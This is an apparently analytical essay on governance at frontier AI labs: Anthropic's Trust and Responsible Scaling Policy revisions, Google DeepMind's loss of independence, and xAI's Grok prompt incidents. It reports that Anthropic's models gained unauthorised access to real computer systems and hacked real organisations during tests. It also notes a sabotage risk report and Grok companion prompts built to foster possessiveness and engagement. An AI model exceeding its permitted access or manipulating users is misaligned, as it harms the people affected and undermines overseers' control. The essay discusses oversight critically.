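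Shareholders could also weaken the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that a large enough majority of them could change its powers without the trustees' consent. That criticism predates the prospectus. If the rule still applies and the founders' 50.1 per cent counts towards the majority, outside investors could not change the Trust without the founders, but the two groups could still change it together.

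After OpenAI dismissed Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same could happen there. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told them it could not. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* took such assurances as evidence that the Trust would not be a meaningful check. The commenter also thought the law was less of an obstacle than Israel had implied. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors could put the public interest ahead of shareholders' profits and still win in court, provided they had considered both.

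Even with the legal authority to dismiss Amodei, directors elected by the Trust would face much the same practical problem as OpenAI's directors did. Employees and investors could resist, and the other founders might leave with him. The Trust is more likely to exert influence by choosing directors early and asking for outside reviews than by suddenly trying to replace the chief executive.

### Why version 3.0 dropped the pause commitment

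Anthropic's first RSP, in 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, which set out stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the older policy as matching each level of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. The policy left some room for interpretation. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised that if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

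Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk reliably low are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other developers don't. Anthropic lists its own plans in a public "Frontier Safety Roadmap" as goals it will grade itself on, not as hard commitments.

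In the current text, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also wait if all its competitors with such models can make that argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. The policy does not require a delay when some competitors are close behind and careless, the case that worries most critics. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may choose to pause in any other circumstances.

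The company explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if Anthropic stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development. Anthropic would also lose its chance to study the most advanced models and influence the rules for them. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

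Under the RSP, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. Trustees who disagreed with version 3.0 could therefore have advised against it but had no veto. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, also argued for the change. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky thinks it was a mistake to make such specific commitments and prefers ambitious goals.

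Mowshowitz objected in a second post that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. For example, someone might have taken a job there because the company had said it would stop if its safeguards were inadequate. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always described the RSP as an explicit commitment and had said that outsiders should hold the company to it. The commenter excepted Karnofsky, whose statements had seemed consistent. Another replied that Karnofsky had written a report supporting "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises specific safeguards if a model shows a specific danger.

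The employees' earlier statements are the best available evidence of how people inside the company understood the old policy. They suggest that leadership changed something many staff had regarded as fixed, though they do not show how many opposed the new policy.

In October 2026, Amodei defended the revision in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his argument as a claim that the company needed the flexibility. Amodei also defended Anthropic's strategy of a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that responsible development is possible and so raises the standard for others. He listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, including support for California's SB 53 and strict safeguards against biological misuse. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic also paused some evaluations after its models had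 gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, although the RSP no longer contained a general commitment to pause.

The collective action argument is serious, because a promise to stop regardless of what others do could leave the most careless company in the lead. But it depends on the assumption that Anthropic doesn't affect how fast its competitors move. If they are moving fast partly because Anthropic is, they might slow down if it did. The argument also applies to nearly every company in a race, so a competitor could use it to excuse much weaker safeguards. A commitment to pause is most valuable when keeping it requires a large sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew its own before it had to make one.

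### Who judges the results

The lower of the old policy's two thresholds for AI research was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. Two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic reported that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed this threshold. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but called the assessment "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

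Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. If more computing power and better algorithms each normally triple a model's effective scale every year, together they multiply it by 9. At double speed, one year would bring two years' progress and multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

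In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model crosses the threshold only if progress actually accelerates. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, and the tools merely prevented the slowdown, the model would not cross the threshold, even though research was twice as fast as it would have been without them. Anthropic's reason is that progress might then continue at a steady rate, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement.

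This definition also affects how much outside scrutiny Anthropic must accept. Anthropic must get a full outside review only when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed this threshold. If its leaders conclude that no model has crossed it, they aren't automatically required to let an outsider check. The Trust can use its new power to request a review anyway.

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings.

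A model might rate itself as having led a task when a researcher had already made the important choices, or miss discussions that left no written record. If Anthropic used a different model for the later ratings, that change could account for part of the increase. Researchers could check the model's ratings by rating a random sample of tasks themselves, without seeing its answers, and comparing the results. An outside assessor would have to choose the sample for the public to put much trust in the comparison.

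The index does not directly measure the speed of research either. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, a project would take 74 per cent of its original time, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), well short of a doubling. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with tasks it does not lead, or smaller, since people need time to check its work.

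Outside reviewers provide a more independent judgement. The RSP requires them to have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with people there. They receive the Risk Report with very few redactions, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. They may publish their disagreements with the report's reasoning and say whether the public version omits anything important, but must not reveal confidential information, such as a model's architecture or size.

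According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk reporting in 2026 but agreed that the risk was low. The criticism still matters, because a weak method may give the right answer while models are unable to do much damage, and then fail with a more capable one. If Anthropic kept the method because METR agreed with the result, it would miss the most useful part of the review. METR can keep objecting, but the chief executive and the RSO decide whether the assessment is adequate.

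Anthropic's account of its own security incidents also shows why outside judgement is useful, since leaders with a background in safety can still prefer the explanation that is more convenient for their company. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic described its models' hacking of real organisations during tests as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, and not as evidence that the models had misaligned goals. A misconfigured test may explain how a model got internet access, but not why it then attacked someone. Anthropic later retreated from this statement, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

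### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He helped build the company's models and was not on its safety staff. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a new model learns from vast amounts of data. He posted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that they were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

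Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, before any of his shares vested. He therefore had no shares whose value he might want to protect or raise, but he also had little time to see how the company made decisions. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, and that he worried about what companies would later do under pressure to win.

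A researcher who left Anthropic had moved there from OpenAI because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. However, he had come to believe that no company could responsibly develop AI with superhuman abilities unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. Earlier that year, an Anthropic safety researcher had also drawn attention by leaving to pursue poetry and warning that the world was in danger.

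A week after resigning, Coxon said Anthropic's leaders justified taking part in the race by its expected consequences, and that this reasoning was wrong even if the race was inevitable. 凤凰网科技's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026) reports his claim that Anthropic had largely started the latest race towards AI that improves itself, because it believed one would happen anyway. He said the resulting pressure had led OpenAI to give up side projects such as its video generator Sora. He also thought Anthropic's leaders were too suspicious of the Chinese and US governments to believe that negotiations could work.

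This also directly challenges the argument for version 3.0. Anthropic relaxed its commitment because competitors might not stop, but Coxon believes Anthropic helped make them hurry. OpenAI's decision to drop Sora is weak evidence by itself, since it could have had other commercial reasons. But if Coxon is even partly right, Anthropic should consider its influence on competitors when it weighs the downsides of staying at the forefront.

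ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that the company did not immediately respond to requests for comment, but that two current employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

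paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes Amodei's own answer: "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier followed on 12 September, but he did not accept that Anthropic should withdraw from the race. He told CNN around the same time that if the company moved too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology, which would also make a bad outcome much more likely.

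### Shared convictions and independent criticism

Hubinger's statement supports the view that safety objections are more likely to succeed when leaders share the concern behind them. He could say publicly that his employer lacked a plan for its central problem, and the chief executive largely agreed with a similar warning. An Anthropic employee who reports a weak test does not first have to convince anyone that such tests matter. Coxon's statement that he had seen no compromise on safety also counts in the company's favour, especially because he was criticising it at the time.

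But the same convictions can make it harder to challenge the company's strategy. Anthropic's leaders believe that careful people should build the most advanced models because others will build them anyway. A safety researcher can propose a better filter within that plan, but proposing that Anthropic stop means rejecting it. Coxon's main objection was of this latter kind, and Amodei agreed with him about the danger but not about the remedy. People who disagree with the plan may also be less likely to join Anthropic or stay there, so its leaders may hear fewer arguments against it from colleagues they trust.

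Shared convictions probably help most with decisions about particular tests and safeguards, and least with decisions about whether to build a model. If the RSO refused to approve a release that Amodei wanted, that would be good evidence that the officer can act as an independent critic. The refusal might never become public, but METR could look for one now that it has access to the company's internal records. The Trust could also elect a director who doubts that Anthropic must stay at the forefront. Its trustees have no financial stake in that question, and the founders' votes do not decide who fills the Trust's seats.

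## Google DeepMind: a laboratory inside a larger company

Unlike Anthropic's founders, DeepMind's gave up control of their company. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the London laboratory in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. Hassabis continued to run it, but executives at Google and its parent company, Alphabet, could overrule him. Much like safety staff elsewhere, he could argue for an objective but did not have the final say. DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to regain some of that authority.

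### The ethics board promised in 2014

Google reportedly paid £400 million for DeepMind and agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of its AI. Google announced the purchase without mentioning the board, which the public learned about through a leak. Three years later, the *Guardian* published *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that the board had met only once, in 2015.

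In 2019, 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* summarised a profile in the *Economist*'s magazine *1843*. According to the profile, a contract gave the board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. The board's members were not known, though all three founders were rumoured to be among them.

If this second-hand account is right, Google had agreed to pay for the research without controlling its most valuable result. But the board would take control only once AGI existed, and someone would have to decide when that was. Google could use everything DeepMind built before then. In 2018, for example, DeepMind's commercial health work moved to Google's health division, which raised fears about data privacy. A board that included the founders would have been a check on Google but would have done little to check the founders.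 Anthropic's Trust, a later attempt at independent control, excludes people with a financial stake in the company.

### The end of the talks in 2021

DeepMind's managers also negotiated for a legal structure that would make the lab more independent of Google. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report on the talks. The managers proposed options including a partial spin-out and a legal form used by nonprofit groups. Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* identifies this board as the Advanced Technology Review Council.

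Alphabet had a reasonable case for refusing DeepMind independence. It had covered DeepMind's large losses for years, and independence could have left its shareholders paying for research they could not direct or fully profit from. The case for independence was that a company funded by advertising should not decide alone what to do with a technology that might affect everyone.

DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when Google wanted to buy and they could still refuse. Afterwards they depended on Google for money and computers. According to the *New York Times*, they tried to break away in 2017, and Google responded by raising pay for them and their staff. OpenAI's employees had a stronger position in 2023 because Microsoft was ready to hire all of them.

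Hassabis has had a chance to give his version of DeepMind's history to Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the biography *The Infinity Machine*. The two spoke for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Google has not published the 2014 contract, so it is unclear whether the promise about AGI is still in force.

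### From laboratory to product division

In April 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI research team, and Hassabis became head of the combined unit. The merger gave him more influence over Google's products, but it also made his laboratory responsible for Gemini, the model that many of them depend on. DeepMind Technologies, the unit's British company, describes its work in its accounts as research and development services for other companies in the group.

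In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Kavukcuoglu told staff they had to work with "absolute intention and velocity".

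Three DeepMind engineers interviewed for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) saw the change as a further loss of independence. One said reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for some time. Google denied that power was shifting from London to its Californian headquarters and said the unit would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. The company also had a commercial reason to intervene, because its next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed several release dates.

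Aghion and Tirole's model helps explain why success reduced the laboratory's freedom. Google's executives had little reason to study DeepMind's choices closely while it was publishing papers on protein folding and board games, but Gemini gave them a strong one. Google co-founder Sergey Brin returned from retirement to work on AI, and one engineer described him as "incredibly hands-on".

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, left on the day of the reshuffle to start Discovery Loop, an independent public benefit corporation. He told the *New York Times* that the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Dean had to leave Google to get a legal structure with a public purpose, which DeepMind's managers had failed to get. His company will still depend on Google as an investor and cloud provider.

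### Who approves a Gemini model

A committee inside Google DeepMind, the Launch Review forum, approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Google's description does not specify who sits on the forum, whether safety staff have a vote, or whether Pichai can overrule it. OpenAI and Anthropic both name the final decision-makers in their frameworks.

Google has described several other bodies over the years. Version 2.0 of its safety framework, from February 2025, listed two DeepMind councils among the bodies that could approve the response to a dangerous capability.

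| Body | What Google or press reports have disclosed about its members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | No names in Google's description | Approves model releases |
| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg in 2025 | Reviews risks from very capable AI |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chaired in 2025 by Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the head of responsibility | Reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles |
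| AGI Futures Council | Members of Google's senior management and Alphabet's board | Advises management and the board on long-term questions |
| Advanced Technology Review Council | Mostly Google executives, according to reports from 2021 | Was to review DeepMind's work after the independence talks |

The AGI Futures Council brings Alphabet's directors into discussions about AI. It makes recommendations on long-term opportunities and risks but does not approve models.

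The current rules are in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and lower "tracked" levels for significant harm. The levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research or acts against its developers' intentions.

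Staff assess a new model before its first release outside the company. They set an alert threshold below each critical level to warn them before a model reaches it. After an alert, they judge how close the model is to the level, add safeguards if necessary and estimate the remaining risk. A model that has reached a critical level also needs a safety case. Google then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

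Google can also move the alert threshold. Suppose staff believe that a model becomes critical at a score of 80 on a hacking test, and set the alert at 60. A new model scores 62, and experts conclude that it is still far from dangerous. The framework lets them raise the alert to 70, so a later model that scores 68 would not set it off. This makes sense if the experts have learned that the test exaggerates a model's ability. But if the same people want the next model to ship on time, they have a reason to reach that conclusion too easily.

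Other provisions give the company similar discretion. Google may release a model to a small number of trusted testers without the full assessment if "the appropriate governance function" finds the risk acceptable. It may accept weaker security than it recommends if it judges the level adequate, for instance because competitors protect similar models no better. It also counts a risk as smaller when other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards. This is one consideration among several, and Google does not require the extra approval that Anthropic does for such arguments. Google acknowledges that its judgements will often be partly subjective and that it is "balancing safety with innovation".

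For misuse risks such as hacking, the framework requires an assessment of residual risk only before external release, so it would not have required one before a decision like OpenAI's to resume its hacking tests in July 2026. The rules on automated AI research also cover high-risk internal use, but not further development.

An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version better overall but calls its governance section "thin" and criticises the limited accountability to outsiders. Stelling and colleagues had given an earlier version the lowest governance score among the frameworks of the five main developers.

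### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, but did not publish a model card reporting how it had tested the model. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke promises Google had made to the US government in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that Google had already tested its safety and would publish a model card once the model was generally available. The missing model card is therefore not evidence that Google skipped the tests. But customers were already using the model, and outsiders could not check the results.

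Google published a short model card about three weeks after the release. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called it "meager" and worrisome. Google replied that it would publish a fuller report "once per model family". Bankston warned that Google might then publish nothing separate on versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. Fortune also found that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because the company did not consider it a "frontier model".

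In each case the developer had promised to report on a certain kind of release, then decided for itself whether a particular release qualified. Google called its release "experimental", and OpenAI called its own "not frontier". Such categories make some sense, because a full report on every small update would take safety staff away from testing. But a report that appears weeks after a release cannot help outsiders challenge the decision to release. Late reporting also removes a deadline that safety staff could have used, since an executive who has to publish test results on launch day has a reason to wait for them.

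Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. In November 2025 it published a report on severe risks with the launch, explaining how it had tested the model against its critical levels and why it considered the model safe to release. It also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from Apollo Research and other outside evaluators.

### Timnit Gebru and the right to publish

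A 2020 dispute at Google Research concerned a different kind of unfavourable assessment, a paper on the risks of large language models called *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Timnit Gebru, co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, which was outside DeepMind, wrote it with colleagues at Google and the University of Washington. The paper argued that training these models used a lot of energy, that their training data was full of prejudice and too large to examine properly, and that people would mistake fluent text for understanding. Google was already using such a model in its search engine.

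In November 2020 a Google manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google did not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied on 2 December that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. It also objected to an email in which she had criticised the company's treatment of women and minorities. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

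Dean, who then led Google's AI research, defended the decision, writing that the paper fell short of the company's standard for publication because it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said that the authors had submitted it only a day before the deadline, while reviewers needed two weeks. Gebru's colleagues replied that almost half of all papers reached the internal reviewers with a day's notice or less. If they were right, Google was enforcing a rule against her that it often ignored for others.

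A company can fairly expect research published under its name to be accurate, and the paper may well have needed more references. But authors can usually add references in an afternoon, and an academic conference accepted the paper after its own review. Gebru and her outside co-authors published it in March 2021, so Google's instruction did not keep the argument from the public. Management could decide only whether the argument appeared as the view of Google's own experts, which would have given it more weight with customers and regulators.

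Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics", and that managers had asked some authors to adopt a more positive tone. It is reasonable to review papers both for quality and for their effect on the company's reputation, but combining the two makes it hard for a researcher to know which kind of objection her paper has met. Google could have separated them by having reviewers with no responsibility for its products judge the science, and by requiring managers to put any commercial objection in writing.

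Thousands of employees and academics protested against Gebru's departure, and Pichai apologised that it had led some staff to doubt their place at Google. In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, who had searched her own work emails for evidence about Gebru's treatment. Google said she had moved confidential files out of the company. As with the three researchers at OpenAI, outsiders could not easily tell whether the cause was a breach of security rules or a conflict over criticism.

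### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

Google's staff have had more success with a protest about the company's aims. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. They objected to the project's purpose and wrote that Google should not be in the business of war. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

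According to *TIME*, DeepMind's leaders obtained a promise when Google bought the company in 2014 that the military would never use their technology. Later critics could cite this promise. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 per cent of the unit, signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts. They were particularly concerned about Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. They also asked for a new body to prevent military use of DeepMind's models, similar to what the ethics board should have been. Google replied that Nimbus was not meant for classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

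In February 2025 Google removed the promise on weapons and surveillance from its principles, which angered many engineers, according to Nolan. Employees who opposed a weapons project could no longer argue that it broke the company's rules and had to persuade leadership to change its objective.

### The Pentagon agreement of April 2026

Google agreed in April 2026 that the US Department of Defense could use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, because they feared the military would use the model for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, publicly called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

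Google can argue that elected governments should decide how to defend a country and that a company's engineers have no mandate to set limits stricter than the law. But a promise of lawful use leaves Google with little to judge for itself, and activity on a classified network is hard to monitor. In Fama and Jensen's terms, Google ratified the use of its model and left most of the monitoring to the customer.

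Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's safety team for more than two years, spent months arguing against the agreement inside the company and tried to win Dean's support. He resigned in June, citing the agreement as the trigger. His experience resembles Leike's at OpenAI, except that even a sympathetic head of DeepMind might not have been able to help him, because the decision was the parent company's to make.

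It is unclear why staff succeeded in 2018 and failed in 2026. Nearly 5 per cent of roughly 85,000 employees signed the 2018 letter, while about 0.3 per cent of roughly 190,000 signed the 2026 one. Nolan reports that many employees hardly noticed the 2026 agreement. Google's competitors had also changed their position. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements, so Google could say that refusing would not keep AI away from the military. When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Google's leaders had therefore seen that a developer could refuse but might be penalised for it.

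Many people resigned from DeepMind that summer. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for work on protein structures, and several other leading researchers moved to competitors. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of aggressive recruitment, frustration at falling behind, and the chance to own shares in a company before it went public, so the resignations are not good evidence of a protest.

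In May 2026 some of the London staff tried a more formal method and began a campaign to have Google recognise a union. Nolan describes this as the first such attempt at a leading AI laboratory. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. By August the two sides disagreed about which employees the union would represent.

A recognised union would protect its members better than an open letter does, because Google would have to negotiate with it. But when a British union wins recognition through the statutory procedure, the employer only has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Google would have to negotiate about what its models are for only if it separately agreed to.

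## xAI and Meta: companies controlled by one person

Elon Musk at xAI and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta are each chief executive and chairman, and each has enough votes to choose his company's directors. A board that rejected one of his objectives could not expect to stay in office. Sundar Pichai, by contrast, runs Google but does not hold the votes that could remove him.

### Votes and boards

Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023. xAI bought his social network X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) uses the name SpaceXAI for the business behind Grok.

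SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for that sale, describes Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. Class B holders alone elect a majority of the board. The company expected Musk to hold about 82.4 per cent of the votes after the sale. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap* (2026) put Musk's share of the votes at 84 per cent in late November, when SpaceX was negotiating a merger with Tesla.

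Before the sale, a group of investors objected to the arrangement in a letter, which Fortune (2026) quotes. They pointed out that only the Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, and that he controls those votes, so he can't be fired without his own consent. They put his share of the equity at 42 per cent, so other shareholders carry most of the financial risk.

Zuckerberg has a smaller majority at Meta. PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page on a shareholder proposal, reports that he has 61 per cent of the votes with roughly 13 per cent of the stock, because he owns nearly all the Class B shares, which have ten votes each. Meta (2026) reported in a filing that about 1,758 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares were represented at its annual meeting in May. Class B therefore had 3,423 million votes, almost twice as many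 as Class A. Zuckerberg could have defeated a proposal even if every Class A shareholder at the meeting had backed it. Shareholders rejected all the outside investors' proposals that day, according to Barchart (2026).

OpenAI's board had the formal right to dismiss Altman in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. SpaceX's directors do not have the right to dismiss Musk. Meta's directors could in principle dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then replace them. Directors at SpaceX and Meta still have their legal duties and can advise, question or resign.

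One argument for this kind of control is that a founder whom investors cannot remove can give up revenue for safety without fearing for his job. Altman may find this harder because he has to keep investors and staff on his side. But a safety researcher who fails to persuade such a founder has nobody higher to appeal to.

### Three changes to Grok in 2025

A chatbot's system prompt, its standing instructions, is the easiest part of its objective to change. An engineer can edit a sentence and alter the answers every user gets within minutes, without retraining the model.

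In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder and chief engineer of xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that xAI reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out and that "Elon was not involved at any point". He added that the system was working as it should, since xAI lets anyone read the prompts.

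Publishing the prompt let outsiders find the instruction, but only after xAI had put it into use. If Babuschkin's account is right, one employee could change what Grok told the public about the company's owner, and no reviewer stopped him.

It happened again in May, when Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt that had bypassed its review process, but did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish the prompts on a public code site, prevent staff from changing them without review, and have people monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

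The July episode is harder to attribute to a rogue employee. In June, Musk had publicly complained that Grok repeated what established media said, and had promised to fix it. xAI then instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologised. It blamed an update that had brought back old instructions and made Grok echo users' extremist posts. It did not say who had approved the update or whether safety staff had seen it. Musk had publicly set the direction, but this does not show that he chose the wording or foresaw the result.

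The effect of the prompts for Grok's companion characters, by contrast, was intended. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation, obtained instructions from the code of Grok's website and verified them. The instructions told one character, Ani, to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Others told characters to keep a conversation going when it stalled. Two unnamed people said that Musk, who had returned to the office after leaving his government post in May, promoted a new measure, "user active seconds", which recorded how long people spent talking to Grok. OpenAI had not told ChatGPT to be possessive, although it had also weighed measures of use against its testers' judgement.

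### The warnings before the images of early 2026

In late December 2025 users found they could tag Grok under a photograph on X and ask it to undress the person in it. Many of the people were women who had not consented, and some were children. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days ending 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Another nonprofit, AI Forensics, analysed more than 20,000 Grok images from the week ending 1 January. Just over half of the images of people showed them in underwear, bikinis or similar clothing, and 2 per cent showed people who looked 18 or younger.

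xAI's own rules already prohibited this. Gold, in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, a CNN report, quotes its acceptable use policy, which forbids pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children. The failure lay in the safeguards, and in the decision to connect the image tools to a network with hundreds of millions of users.

Both investigations reported that staff had warned of the problem, though nearly all of this evidence comes from anonymous sources. Two of them told Siddiqui and colleagues that X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities, possibly illegally. X usually found abusive images of children by matching them against a database of known ones, a method that would miss newly generated images. One person who worked on Grok's image generator said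 requests to undress people had been common since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90 per cent of them.

It was also hard to get the warnings to the people who could act on them. Two people said X's safety teams struggled to work out which xAI team to contact, even though xAI had owned X since March. Gold's sources said those teams had little or no oversight of what Grok posted.

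xAI itself had few people to receive a warning. Two sources told the *Post* that its AI safety team, which was meant to prevent major harms such as help with cyberweapons, had two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other competitors had dozens. A few senior staff carried other safety duties, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving. Gold names them as Vincent Stark, head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led work on safety in the later stages of training; and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour. Neither report gives their reasons, so their departures are not evidence of a protest. They did leave xAI with less expertise just as it added image editing to X.

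### Musk's part

The claim that Musk personally resisted safeguards comes mainly from unnamed sources. One told Gold that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" and that, at a meeting a few weeks before the scandal, he "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image and video generator. Another said staff had consistently raised concerns with him about inappropriate content. Two former employees made similar claims to The Verge, according to The Decoder. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship.

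Ashley St. Clair told the *Post* on the record that Musk had often shown her messages in which he asked xAI's engineers to make Grok more "based", roughly meaning more defiant of polite opinion. She had an unusual chance to see his messages, but she also had reasons to be hostile, since she was in a custody dispute with him over their child and was the subject of abusive Grok images.

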